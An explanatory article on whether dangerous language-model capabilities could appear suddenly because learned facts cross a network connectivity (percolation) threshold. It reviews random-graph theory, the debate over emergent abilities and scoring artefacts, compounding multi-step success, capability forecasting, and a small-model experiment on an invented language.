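# Knowledge connectivity thresholds and the sudden appearance of dangerous AI capabilities

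## How separate facts could connect, and what "suddenly" would mean

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from an enormous body of text. It picks up facts, such as where a person was born, which city is a country's capital, or what an error message means. A single fact has limited use. Much of the value comes from composition, which means combining separately learned facts or skills to reach a result the model never learned directly.

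The connectivity hypothesis is a conjecture, based on the mathematics of networks, about when composition starts to work on a large scale. If links appear one at a time between scattered points, the points first form many small clusters. Then, within a fairly narrow range of link density, one cluster grows to include a sizable share of all the points. The density at which this change begins is called the connectivity threshold (physicists say percolation threshold), and that cluster is called the giant component. If a model's knowledge is a network like this, abilities that need many facts in sequence could appear at roughly the same time, even though the model learned the facts at a steady pace.

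The worry for AI safety is that developers may get too little warning of dangerous abilities. They test new models for these abilities with component tests, which check a single fact, skill or step, and end-to-end tests, which set the whole multi-step task. If the connectivity hypothesis is right, component scores could rise slowly for a long time while end-to-end scores stay near zero, and then end-to-end scores could rise faster than anyone had planned for.

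### Facts as links

*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026), a study of where multi-step reasoning happens inside language models, includes the question "What is the capital of Rod Laver's country?", written in Korean. Answering it takes two facts, that Laver, a tennis player, is Australian and that the capital of Australia is Canberra. If Laver, Australia and Canberra are points and each fact is a link between two of them, the path from Laver to the answer is two links long. This is called a two-hop question, and Australia, which joins the two facts but isn't named in the question, is called the bridge entity.

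*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) defines multi-hop questions in a general form. A fact is a triple (e, r, e′), where the relation r is a function that takes the entity e to the entity e′. A question with k hops applies k such functions in a row, and k can be greater than two. Every entity between the first and the last is a bridge.

A model can follow such a path in two ways. It can write out the intermediate steps before its answer ("Laver is Australian, so..."), which is called chain of thought, or it can work through them internally and write only "Canberra", which is called latent reasoning. A model can also combine the two. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that if each written step covers two hops instead of one, a chain of thought of the same length can in theory reach twice the depth.

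The idea that such networks might have a threshold got its name from *The Concept Percolation Hypothesis* (Lubana et al., 2024), a workshop paper on small models trained on an artificial language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a later text on the theory of deep learning, states that a capability appears if and only if "a learned-regularity graph percolates". In that version, the points are concepts or rules of grammar, and the links are compatibilities between them. So people who use the idea do not all have the same network in mind, and a threshold in a network of grammar rules would tell us little about a network of facts.

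### The random graph and its threshold

The standard model of a connectivity threshold is the random graph, which the mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi studied around 1960. It has N points, and each possible pair is linked with the same small probability p, independently of the others. The average number of links per point, called the mean degree, is c = p(N − 1). Newman's *Random graphs as models of networks* illustrates low and high density with conversations. A network linking people who have talked to each other in the last 60 seconds is probably too sparse to have a giant component, but a network linking people who have ever talked certainly has one.

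The changeover comes at c = 1. Hartmann and Weigt give a simple argument for this in *Phase Transitions in Combinatorial Optimization Problems*. Any starting point has c neighbours on average, and each neighbour leads to another c points, so the expected number of points exactly k steps away is c to the power k. If c is below 1, this number shrinks with every step, and a search outward from the starting point soon dies out. If c is above 1, the number grows, and there is a real chance that the search continues until it has covered a large part of the network.

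A short derivation in *The structure and function of complex networks* gives the size of the giant component too. Write g for the share of all points inside it. A point lies outside the giant component only if every one of its neighbours does, and for a point with k links the probability of that is (1 − g) to the power k. In a large random graph the number of links per point follows a Poisson distribution with mean c. Averaging over that distribution gives 1 − g = exp(−cg), or

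g = 1 − exp(−cg).

The equation always has the solution g = 0. For c up to 1, this is the only solution that makes sense as a share. When c is above 1, there is also a positive solution, which is the size of the giant component. It has no simple formula, but a computer can find it quickly.

| Mean degree c | Share of points in the giant component, g | Chance that two random points are both in it, g² |
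|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The last column is arguably the one that matters for composition, because a path can connect a question's starting point to its answer only if both are in the same cluster.

In a network of a million points, the largest cluster has dozens of points when the mean degree is 0.5, on the order of 10,000 when it is exactly 1, and about 583,000 when it is 1.5. At 1.5, every other cluster is far smaller than the largest.

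### Steep, but without a jump

The share g grows continuously from zero once the mean degree c passes 1. Just above that threshold it is about 2(c − 1), so a mean degree of 1.01 gives a giant component with about 2% of the points. *Explosive percolation in graphs* (2011) cites ordinary random percolation as the textbook example of a continuous transition. Kauffman and Roli (2024), writing about the origin of life, say that a giant component "suddenly" arises when the number of links reaches half the number of points (which is mean degree 1, since each link has two ends). They incorrectly call this a first-order, or discontinuous, phase transition, in which the measured quantity would jump at the critical point.

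Only the slope of g changes abruptly at c = 1. Adding links leaves g at zero until the mean degree reaches 1, after which each increase of 0.01 adds about two percentage points at first. Raising g from zero to 80% still requires doubling the number of links, which takes the mean degree from 1 to 2.

Simulations can make a steep but continuous change look like a jump. In 2009 Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer studied a variant in which each step draws two candidate links at random and keeps only one, for example the one whose two clusters have the smaller product of sizes. This holds back the growth of large clusters, so the giant component forms quickly once it starts to form. They reported what they called conclusive numerical evidence of a true jump, with the giant component growing to at least half of all points in a vanishingly small fraction of the steps. Riordan and Warnke (2011) then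 proved, in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, that neither this rule nor any other of its type produces a jump. Since specialists mistook a continuous change for a jump even in a network of abstract points, a steep curve from a handful of AI models is weak evidence of a discontinuity.

The threshold is also less sharp in small networks. At the threshold, the largest cluster in a network of N points has a size of order N to the power 2/3. That is around 1% of the network for a million points, around 10% for 1,000 points, and over 20% for 100 points. The theoretical curve has a sharp corner only for an infinite network, and the corner is rounded in Hartmann and Weigt's plots of averages over simulated graphs with 100 and 1,000 points. The network of facts relevant to one specialised task may well be closer to these sizes than to a million.

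Random graphs do show genuine jumps when the connection requirement is stricter. The 3-core is the largest group of points in which every member has at least three links to other members. Hartmann and Weigt show that it is negligible until the average number of links per point reaches about 3.35, then appears at once with about 27% of all points. This is relevant to tasks that need several ingredients at once, for which a single path is not enough.

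### The threshold concerns long paths

The expected number of points k steps away is c to the power k, so the threshold hardly shows over short distances. When the mean degree c rises from 0.9 to 1.1, the expected number of points two steps away rises from 0.81 to 1.21, or about 50%, while the number twenty steps away rises from 0.12 to 6.7, a factor of 55. A test made up of two-hop questions would show no sharp change as the network passed the threshold.

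The same goes for any model that can follow only a fixed number of hops. If the limit is h, the model reaches on average c + c² + ... + c^h points from a given start, and this number rises smoothly as c increases.

Paths are also longest just after the giant component forms. *The structure and function of complex networks* estimates the typical distance across a network of N points with mean degree c as log N / log c. With a million points, this is roughly 75 steps at mean degree 1.2, 20 steps at 2, and 13 steps at 3. So there could be a stretch in which a model's knowledge is technically connected but most of the paths are too long for the model to use.

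A model that gets better at following links can reach many more points if the network is above the threshold, but hardly any more if it is below. At mean degree 2, a model that improves from two hops to ten goes from reaching about 6 points to about 2,000. At mean degree 0.5, the same improvement takes it from 0.75 points to just under 1. A rapid gain in ability could therefore come from better reasoning over a network that had been above the threshold for some time, without any new facts.

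### Real networks are lumpier

A model's knowledge is unlikely to look like a random graph. *The structure and function of complex networks* calls the random graph "a good straw man" and says researchers rarely use it seriously to model real systems. Real networks cluster, meaning that two neighbours of the same point are often neighbours of each other. In one of the paper's examples, the points are words, and links join words that often appear next to each other in English sentences. Two neighbours of a word are themselves neighbours 44% of the time, against 0.015% in a random graph of the same size and density. Links between points that already share a neighbour add less to how much of the network can be reached.

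Real networks also have hubs, which are points with far more links than most. In a network of facts, hubs would include a country such as Australia but not an obscure laboratory reagent. In Newman's treatment of random graphs with uneven numbers of links, a giant component forms when the average point has more points two steps away than one step away. A few hubs greatly increase the number two steps away, so the threshold can come well before mean degree 1. Hubs also matter when trying to push a network back below its threshold by removing links, through unlearning (changing a trained model so that it no longer has or shows chosen knowledge) or data filtering (leaving the material out of the training data).

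Links between facts can also have a direction. A model that can go from Laver to Australia may not be able to go from Australia to Laver. Directed random graphs still have a single threshold, which comes at an average of one outgoing link per point if the links fall at random.

The random graph shows that when links are added steadily, the number of points reachable from a typical point can grow very unevenly. Its numbers, including the threshold of an average of one link per point, do not carry over to an AI model's knowledge.

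### Three clocks for "suddenly"

Any claim of suddenness needs an axis, and writers on AI use at least three.

"Suddenly" could refer to time within a single training run. As a model sees more text, its scores on some task stay flat and then rise over a small fraction of the run. Lubana et al. had this sense in mind. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), a longer paper on the same experiments, adds a requirement that makes the idea easier to test. A sharp rise on one task is not enough to count as emergence; several tasks should improve together, at the point where the model learns some structure that underlies its data. This fits the network picture well, because a giant component joins many pairs of points within a short span. If connectivity is the cause, the evidence for it should be a joint improvement across tasks rather than a jump on one benchmark.

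Another axis is model size, where the curve has one dot per finished model. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) treats grokking (a delayed, abrupt improvement during training) separately from new abilities that appear with scale, and likens the change with scale to percolation. The points in its network are procedures that a model might come to use. A larger model has more of them available, and the path runs from poor procedures to good ones rather than from a question to its answer. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) is closer to Erdős and Rényi's model, with skills as the points of a random graph. Changes with size can differ from changes during training, since an ability might develop smoothly in every run where it appears and still be absent from all models below a certain size.

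The public and most governments see the third axis, the sequence of releases. Suppose mean degree rises from 0.9 to 1.5 between one release and the next. The change is gradual inside the company, but to outsiders the giant component goes from nothing to 58% of the network all at once. Part of the suddenness therefore comes from the gap between releases.

Releases also bundle many changes together. The essay *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* describes how AI coding agents went from somewhat useful in February 2025 to transformative that November. It attributes this change to skill and reliability rising gradually until handing over the work became worthwhile. This is a threshold in usefulness, which doesn't require a network of connected facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a different example, in which models became sharply better at adding large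 numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, although they had not been missing any facts. The report also notes that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

Aggregate trends do not settle the matter. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. The loss falls over time and helps to forecast a model's strength at that stage, but it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. If models learn to follow links in that later stage, the loss curve would not show it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which write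 long chains of thought. Acceleration means a steeper trend, though, not a jump. Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that talk of a "big leap" presupposes a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI. The share g is a true fraction with a natural zero, but benchmark scores are not, so it is hard to say how big the change between two releases was, let alone what shape it had.

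### Three claims in one hypothesis

The full hypothesis, that dangerous abilities could appear with little warning because knowledge connects, bundles together three claims:

1. A model's knowledge becomes connected at a threshold.
2. The model can follow the connections.
3. Following them yields a harmful ability in practice.

All three have to hold, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

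Training data can contain a two-link path between facts that is of almost no use to the model. *Physics of Language Models* tested latent two-hop reasoning in models trained for the purpose, using about the simplest two-hop question possible, about years of birth. Most of the models stayed close to random guessing. Only the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens (word fragments) of text, began to do better, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text. These models are all small by current standards.

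Henry, Pradhan and Choukir (2026), in *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph*, had language models diagnose faults in wireless networks from recorded traffic, and represented the evidence cited in each diagnosis as a graph. Diagnoses were right more often when their evidence was better connected, with a correlation of up to 0.67. But larger recordings tended to have both better-connected evidence and more accurate diagnoses. After controlling for recording size and simple citation counts, connectivity did not improve predictions of accuracy. Studies of connectivity in AI models face the same problem, because a model with more links between its facts generally also has more facts, more parameters and more training.

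Safety testing already accounts for the danger of combining facts that are harmless on their own. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for scientific risks, splits a model's response into technical claims and rates each one on how easily someone could find the information and how hard it would be to integrate the scattered sources into what the model wrote. A reviewer may rate a response as high-risk even if every claim in it is public, provided that the model is the first to combine the claims into a workable harmful procedure. These ratings measure only the danger in the written answer. Carrying out the procedure would also require materials, equipment and laboratory practice.

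## Sudden jumps in benchmark scores, and the dispute over whether they are real

In the early 2020s, researchers who plotted test scores against model size found that some curves stayed flat as models grew and then rose sharply. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of these curves in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. They also described the change as a phase transition, the term physicists use for what happens at a connectivity threshold. Many of the curves have a simpler explanation, even though they look like good evidence that a model's knowledge can connect all at once.

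### The curves of 2022

One of the tests mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero, even as training compute grew by several orders of magnitude. Scores then jumped at 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (the individual calculations that go into training). Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ FLOPs. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on more than the ability itself, and Wei and colleagues noted that better training data could lower it.

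Scores on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, stayed flat for longer as models grew. Even the largest versions of GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than guessing, and GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters, without the major architectural changes they had suggested.

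Wei, in *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, later counted 67 examples from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and 51 from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Reported jumps were common, though the 51 from MMLU are not independent discoveries, since they are all subjects of one exam. The curves also had few points. PaLM came in three sizes, each about eight times as large as the one before, so a steady rise between two sizes would still have looked like a jump.

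### A jump made by the scoring

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of score could account for the jumps. As models grow, they get steadily better at predicting the next token. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and a test requires an exact match on an answer of k tokens, the model scores about p to the power k. For long answers, that score stays near zero over most of the rise in p, then climbs steeply. If the test instead counts wrong tokens, the expected number is k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. The exact-match formula assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues conceded that they aren't, but the formula still reproduced the shape of the published curves.

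They tested this on four GPT-3 models, with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, by scoring the same answers in two ways. Under exact match, scores on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. Under token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer, the models improved gradually. With more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance under exact match. Their earlier scores of zero came partly from tests too small to detect rare successes.

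Schaeffer and colleagues found hand-labelled jumps under only 4 of 39 scoring methods in BIG-Bench, and two of those methods, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for over 92% of the jumps. Multiple-choice grading gives full marks if the model rates the correct option as the most probable and nothing otherwise. Each question needs only one answer, so errors can't accumulate, but a model can become steadily more confident in the right option without gaining a point until that option overtakes the others. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the truth, the jumps disappeared.

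They also deliberately produced sudden jumps in image models. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and its errors shrink smoothly as the compressed version gets larger. When they counted only the images with an error below a fixed cut-off, the ability to rebuild images seemed to appear suddenly.

The two sides agreed more than the word "mirage" suggests. The 2022 paper had already warned that scoring long answers by exact match could hide gradual progress. It also reported that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' predictions of the right answer were improving while their scores stayed near chance. The discussion section of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* says the paper does not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

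### Ten steps in a row

The same arithmetic applies to any task in which every step has to succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, two steps both succeed with probability p × p, and k steps all succeed with probability p to the power k.

| Chance that one step succeeds | All of 2 steps | All of 10 steps | All of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
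| 0.80 | 64% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 90% | 61% |

As the success rate per step, p, rises from 0.80 to 0.99, an evaluator watching single steps would see a good model get better, while an evaluator watching the ten-step task would see it go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. For a task with k steps, the success rate on the whole task rises with a slope of k times p to the power k − 1, so when p is close to 1, each percentage point gained on the steps adds nearly k points on the whole task. The whole task becomes feasible when the error rate per step falls to around 1/k. A model has an even chance of completing a ten-step task at p = 0.933, and a hundred-step task at p = 0.993.

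*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate s. Under the same assumptions, the length is log s / log p steps. For a 50% success rate, that is about 3 steps when p is 0.80, 13 when it is 0.95, and 69 when it is 0.99.

This explanation is the main alternative to the connectivity hypothesis, because it produces a long flat stretch and a steep rise without any network or threshold. It also fits the 2022 data, in which GPT-3 managed three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters but needed 175 billion for four and five digits. That pattern would be expected if longer answers require a higher p.

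The two explanations share some algebra, which helps to tell them apart. Suppose each point in a network has b possible links onward, and a model knows each link with probability q. The probability that it knows every link in a particular chain of length k is q^k, which is the compounding curve again. But there are about b^k such chains, so the expected number it knows in full is (bq)^k. Here bq is the mean degree, and the threshold lies at bq = 1. Because the threshold comes from having many alternative routes, a benchmark that prescribes one fixed sequence of steps can't reveal it, however steeply its scores rise. Only tasks that let the model find its own route could reveal it.

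Compounding is also easier to check. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), a paper on AI agents doing long tasks, gives the example of four software repairs that each succeed 80% of the time. If the repairs are independent, all four will succeed only 41% of the time, so a low overall score doesn't by itself show that long tasks are especially difficult. The paper proposes measuring the success rate of each stage separately, multiplying the rates, and comparing the product with the actual end-to-end score. If the two match, tests of the individual stages would have been enough to predict the overall score.

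Multiplying the success rates of individual steps often overestimates success on the whole task, because steps affect each other. The same paper cites ChainSWE, a benchmark of linked software bugs, on which agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from correct code but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long tasks to 0.44 in the last third. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) finds a constant rate useful as a baseline but calls its evidence for one "merely suggestive".

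Retries have the opposite effect. If an agent can check each step and attempt it up to three times, a step that works 80% of the time per attempt succeeds 99.2% of the time, assuming the attempts are independent. A task that requires ten such steps then succeeds 92% of the time instead of 11%. An agent that learns to notice its own mistakes could therefore get much better at long tasks while its first-attempt scores stay the same.

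### What partial credit leaves out

A smooth measure may track something other than the ability in question. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied to the mirage argument with the sum 15 + 23. A user wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving credit for closeness is arbitrary and a poor test of whether the model can add. Edit distance also ignores place value. The answers 37 and 98 each have one wrong digit, so they can earn the same credit, although one is off by 1 and the other by 60. A model could improve on this measure by getting leading digits right without learning to carry.

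For a harmful task, full success may also be what matters. A procedure with nine correct steps out of ten might do nothing at all. In that case, the steep curve accurately shows the danger, and the smooth curve of component scores is useful only for anticipating it. Anticipating it this way requires knowing what the components are. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares the problem to an athlete whose jumps improve gradually until they clear a hurdle. It points out that nobody knows how to split many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts before someone has solved them. The computer scientist Tianshi Li made the related objection in Quanta Magazine that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will rise abruptly, or when.

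Some abrupt changes also remain under smoother scoring. Wei showed that on transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, even the loss curve bends sharply at one model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained over 30 models and plotted their scores against pretraining loss instead of size. On eight of twelve tests, the models improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of the school-level maths word problems in GSM8K), they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU and C-Eval, the abrupt change remained when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the correct option.

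This is better evidence for a threshold than the original curves were. Several tests improve together, and their scores climb gradually from a corner in the curve, as the size of the giant component does in a random graph. But the four tests are only two kinds of test, each in two languages, and the experiment doesn't identify a network or what its links would be. The figure of 2.2 is also specific to this training text and its tokenization.

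### Repeating the same training run

Most scaling curves rest on a single training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models at least 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. In one task, models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could do this and a group that mostly couldn't, with few in between.

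As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common result changed from failure to success at a particular size. A laboratory that did only one run per size would probably have reported a jump. On a counting task, the same experiment showed either a clean jump or a nearly straight line, depending on which seeds were picked.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst-predicted token, which changes continuously, so the scoring did not create them. The two groups also count against compounding as the full explanation, since small random differences in p would normally spread the runs around one typical result. Apparently, only some runs had learned a procedure that works for longer numbers.

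There was also a real threshold, at an unexpected point. Models with one layer never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were, and highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Most runs began to succeed only at larger sizes. An ability can therefore be possible well below the size at which it usually appears, and a developer who trains one large model sees only one of the possible outcomes at that size.

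Nobody can afford to train a large language model 200 times, so Zhao and colleagues approximated the experiment by resetting the last part of an existing model, Qwen2.5, and retraining it with 80 different seeds. When 10% of the retraining data came from MMLU, the version with half a billion parameters again split into two groups. What separated them was mainly whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. That is a real difference in behaviour, but it has little to do with connecting facts. (Format can't explain everything: Du and colleagues included another multiple-choice test, RACE, on which scores rose from the start.)

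### Predicting the next jump

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make emerging capabilities easier to forecast. Simple extrapolation had a poor record. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. Only some of the other 28 showed jumps. On the rest, results were noisy, showed no trend, or got worse with larger models. Changes in set-up could also alter the pattern. On a common-sense quiz, one group's scores rose and fell with scale while another's followed a clean trend.

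Giving small models extra training on a task can give an earlier signal, because it makes the ability appear sooner. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, Snell et al. (2024) used this method to predict whether an ability would emerge in models with up to four times as much compute.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, reach much further by giving the small models hints. They show a model the first part of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden, or they blend in the predictions of a stronger model that has seen the solution. Small models that score near zero unaided then get some questions right, and their accuracy rises smoothly as the hints get stronger. A single formula in model size and hint strength, fitted to the small models, gives a forecast for a large model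 with no hints.

On GSM8K, results from models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs predicted the 25.9% score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 percentage points. Ordinary extrapolation from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, including competition mathematics and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This largely answers Wei, who had seen no substantial evidence that smoother measures could predict exact-match scores.

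Hints may help partly because the chance of failure compounds over the steps of a task. If a model completes each of ten steps 80% of the time, revealing the first five raises its chance of finishing from 11% to 33%, which a modest test can measure easily. Random variation still matters. The average error on GSM8K was 10.2 points with a single seed at most model sizes, compared with 3.3 with several seeds.

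The method needs a verified, written-out solution to every question. This is a problem for hazardous tasks that nobody has solved yet, or whose solutions evaluators would rather not write down. Van Adrichem and colleagues did not try the method on safety tests or on long tasks for agents. They also assume that the large model belongs to the same family as the small ones, so a new training method introduced between releases could make their forecasts wrong.

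All these forecasts concern model size. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) instead predicted when an ability called induction would appear within a single training run. A model with this ability notices that a passage is repeating and continues it. Induction depends on a simpler component that looks back at the previous token, and in 30 small models, the time when this component formed predicted almost perfectly when induction would appear. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

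Howe then trained models on an artificial language in which the simpler component was useful on its own. The component formed in all ten runs where induction was impossible, and each time it set off a false alarm. The false alarms stopped when the monitor also required an early trace of the behaviour. Such a monitor still needs a known precursor for every ability it covers, and Howe claims success only for small models.

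## A small model trained on an invented language

Nobody knows what network, if any, underlies the curves from real language models, because their training text is too large and messy for anyone to list its facts and count the links between them. Lubana et al. avoided this problem by inventing a language and training a small model on it. Having written the language's rules, they could calculate how its words should become connected and compare that with the model's progress. The peer-reviewed version of their paper, *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. It is probably still the most direct test of a connectivity threshold in a language model.

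### A stricter definition of emergence

Lubana et al. call a capability emergent only if several tasks improve discontinuously at the same time, just as the model learns a regularity in the process that produced its data. The improvement can come with more data, more computing power or a larger model.

The idea comes from physics. When a liquid crystallises, many of its properties change together because its particles settle into a regular pattern. Physicists track this change with an order parameter, a number that measures how much of the pattern has formed. The equivalent for AI would be a direct test of the regularity, which developers could use to anticipate progress on every task that depends on it.

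This is one of several definitions in use. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) takes its definition from complexity science, where a system has emergent properties if a theory with a few high-level variables can replace a detailed account of its parts, regardless of how quickly those properties appear.

### The language and the tasks

A typical sentence in the invented language is "eAdj19 subj5 has pAdj7 descriptor1496", which means something like "the old lawyer is very tall". A random grammar generates the sentences. The verb phrase gives the subject a property in 40% of cases, has the subject act on an object in 40%, and joins two verb phrases in 20%. Sentences are 4 to 75 words long.

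Further rules determine which words fit together, much as a man can walk but a telephone can't. The language has 900 entities (its nouns) and 18,000 properties, split evenly into 10 classes of 90 entities and 1,800 properties each. Every property in a class is valid for every entity in it, but the training text pairs each entity with only a random 15% of those properties (270). The other valid pairs never appear, and the model can only infer them from the overall pattern.

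The model is tiny, with two layers. Lubana et al. trained it for up to 100,000 steps, each on 128 newly generated strings. It hardly ever saw the same string twice, so the number of steps measures how much data it had seen. About 80% of the training was free generation, in which the model writes a valid sentence of its own. Another 10% was unscrambling, in which it puts shuffled words back in order, and the last 10% was conditional generation, in which it writes a sentence containing given words. Most results are averages over three runs.

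### What the model learned, and when

Grammar came first. After about 100 steps the model began to write grammatical sentences, though it was still poor at unscrambling and conditional generation.

After about 1,000 steps, just as its grammar reached its best level, the model learned which subjects and objects go with which verbs. Its score on this rose from almost zero to perfect. Soon afterwards, it abruptly improved at unscrambling and conditional generation, mainly on sentences that don't involve properties. The model's loss, a continuous measure, dropped at the same points, so harsh scoring can't explain these jumps, though it explains many of the jumps in the mirage dispute.

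The model took far longer to learn properties. For most of the first 10,000 steps, it chose a property that suited the entity only slightly more than 10% of the time, about what random guessing among the ten classes would achieve. The score then began to climb in proportion to the logarithm of training time, gaining about the same number of percentage points with each doubling of the data, and reached roughly 30 to 35%. Scores on the other two tasks began to climb again shortly after the property score did.

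This last change is a bend in the curve, not a jump. It fits the definition in the September 2024 preprint of *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, which required only "nonlinear" improvement, but doesn't really fit the published definition, which requires "discontinuous" improvement. A connectivity threshold would produce a bend, however, since the giant component in a random graph also grows continuously from zero.

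### Inference or memory?

The model might have been memorizing pairs, so Lubana et al. estimated what score memorization could produce. About a quarter of the sentences give an entity a property, so the model had seen about 320,000 such pairings by step 10,000. If it needed to see a pair four times to learn it, it could have learned at most 80,000 of the 1.62 million valid pairs, or about 5%. Adding the 10% from guessing gives 15%, which matches its score at that stage.

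By step 100,000, a model would have seen each pair in the training text about 13 times and could have memorized them all. The same estimate would then put its score at 25%, which is closer than 15% to the observed 30 to 35%. The estimate also seems to assume that the evaluator picks the pairs. In free generation the model picks them, and it could score well by repeating pairs it had already seen.

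The probabilities that the model gave to test sentences are better evidence. After it had learned the rules, it gave sentences with valid but unseen pairs almost the same probability as sentences with pairs from the training text. At the same time, the probability it gave to sentences that mixed words from different classes fell sharply. Memorizing pairs would not explain why the model treated valid unseen pairs so differently from invalid ones.

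### A network with two sides

To explain the slow progress on properties, Lubana et al. represent each class as a bipartite graph, a network with entities on one side and properties on the other. A link joins an entity to a property once the two have appeared together in training.

Suppose the training data includes the statements that a man can walk, a man can be stoic, and a lawyer can walk. Since men and lawyers share a property, the model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic too. In the network, this inference is a path of three links, from lawyer to walk to man to stoic.

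The paper expresses this with a matrix. If the rows are man, lawyer and telephone, and the columns are walk, stoic and ring, the observed pairs are

D = (1 1 0; 1 0 0; 0 0 1).

Multiplying D by its transpose, Dᵀ, counts how many properties each pair of entities shares. One round of inference gives the matrix DDᵀD, where the entry for "stoic lawyer" rises from 0 to 1. Each further round allows paths two links longer, but the entry for "ringing lawyer" stays at 0 after any number of rounds because no path joins the two words.

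The threshold follows from the same branching argument as in an ordinary random graph. Suppose that a class has E entities and K properties, and that L links fall at random between them. An entity then has L/E links on average, and a property has L/K. A search that goes from entities to properties and back to entities multiplies the number of points it reaches by

(L/E) × (L/K) = L²/(EK).

The search keeps growing if this is greater than 1, so the threshold is at L = √(EK).

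For 90 entities and 1,800 properties, the threshold is √162,000, or about 400 links, which is 0.25% of the 162,000 possible pairs. At this point, an average entity has about 4.5 links, while most properties have none. The mean degree across all entities and properties is about 0.43, well below the threshold of 1 for an ordinary random graph, because the entities act as hubs.

The equation for the size of the giant component also has a two-sided version. Let e be the share of entities in it and q the share of properties. Then

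e = 1 − exp(−(L/E)q) and q = 1 − exp(−(L/K)e).

The table gives the solutions for one class. It also shows roughly when the model would have seen that many different pairs, given that each step adds about 32 pairings across the ten classes.

| Different pairs seen in one class | Training step | Entities in the giant component | Properties in the giant component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 130 | about 0 | about 0 |
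| 500 | 160 | 54% | 14% |
| 800 | 250 | 95% | 35% |
| 1,600 | 520 | nearly 100% | 59% |
| 4,000 | 1,400 | nearly 100% | 89% |

With only 90 entities on one side, the corner at 400 links would be well rounded in practice.

### The scaling test

If the bend in the property score marks this threshold, adding properties should delay the bend. The number of links needed grows with √K, and new pairs appear in training at a steady rate, so the bend should come at a training step proportional to √K.

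Lubana et al. varied the number of properties from 14,800 to 38,800 while keeping the number of entities fixed. They divided the training time in each run by √K and plotted the curves together. The bends lined up, as predicted. The earlier improvement, which came from learning grammar, came at the same time even when properties were added. The bends in the property score also lined up in two further tests, one with 1,800 entities and another with two classes instead of ten.

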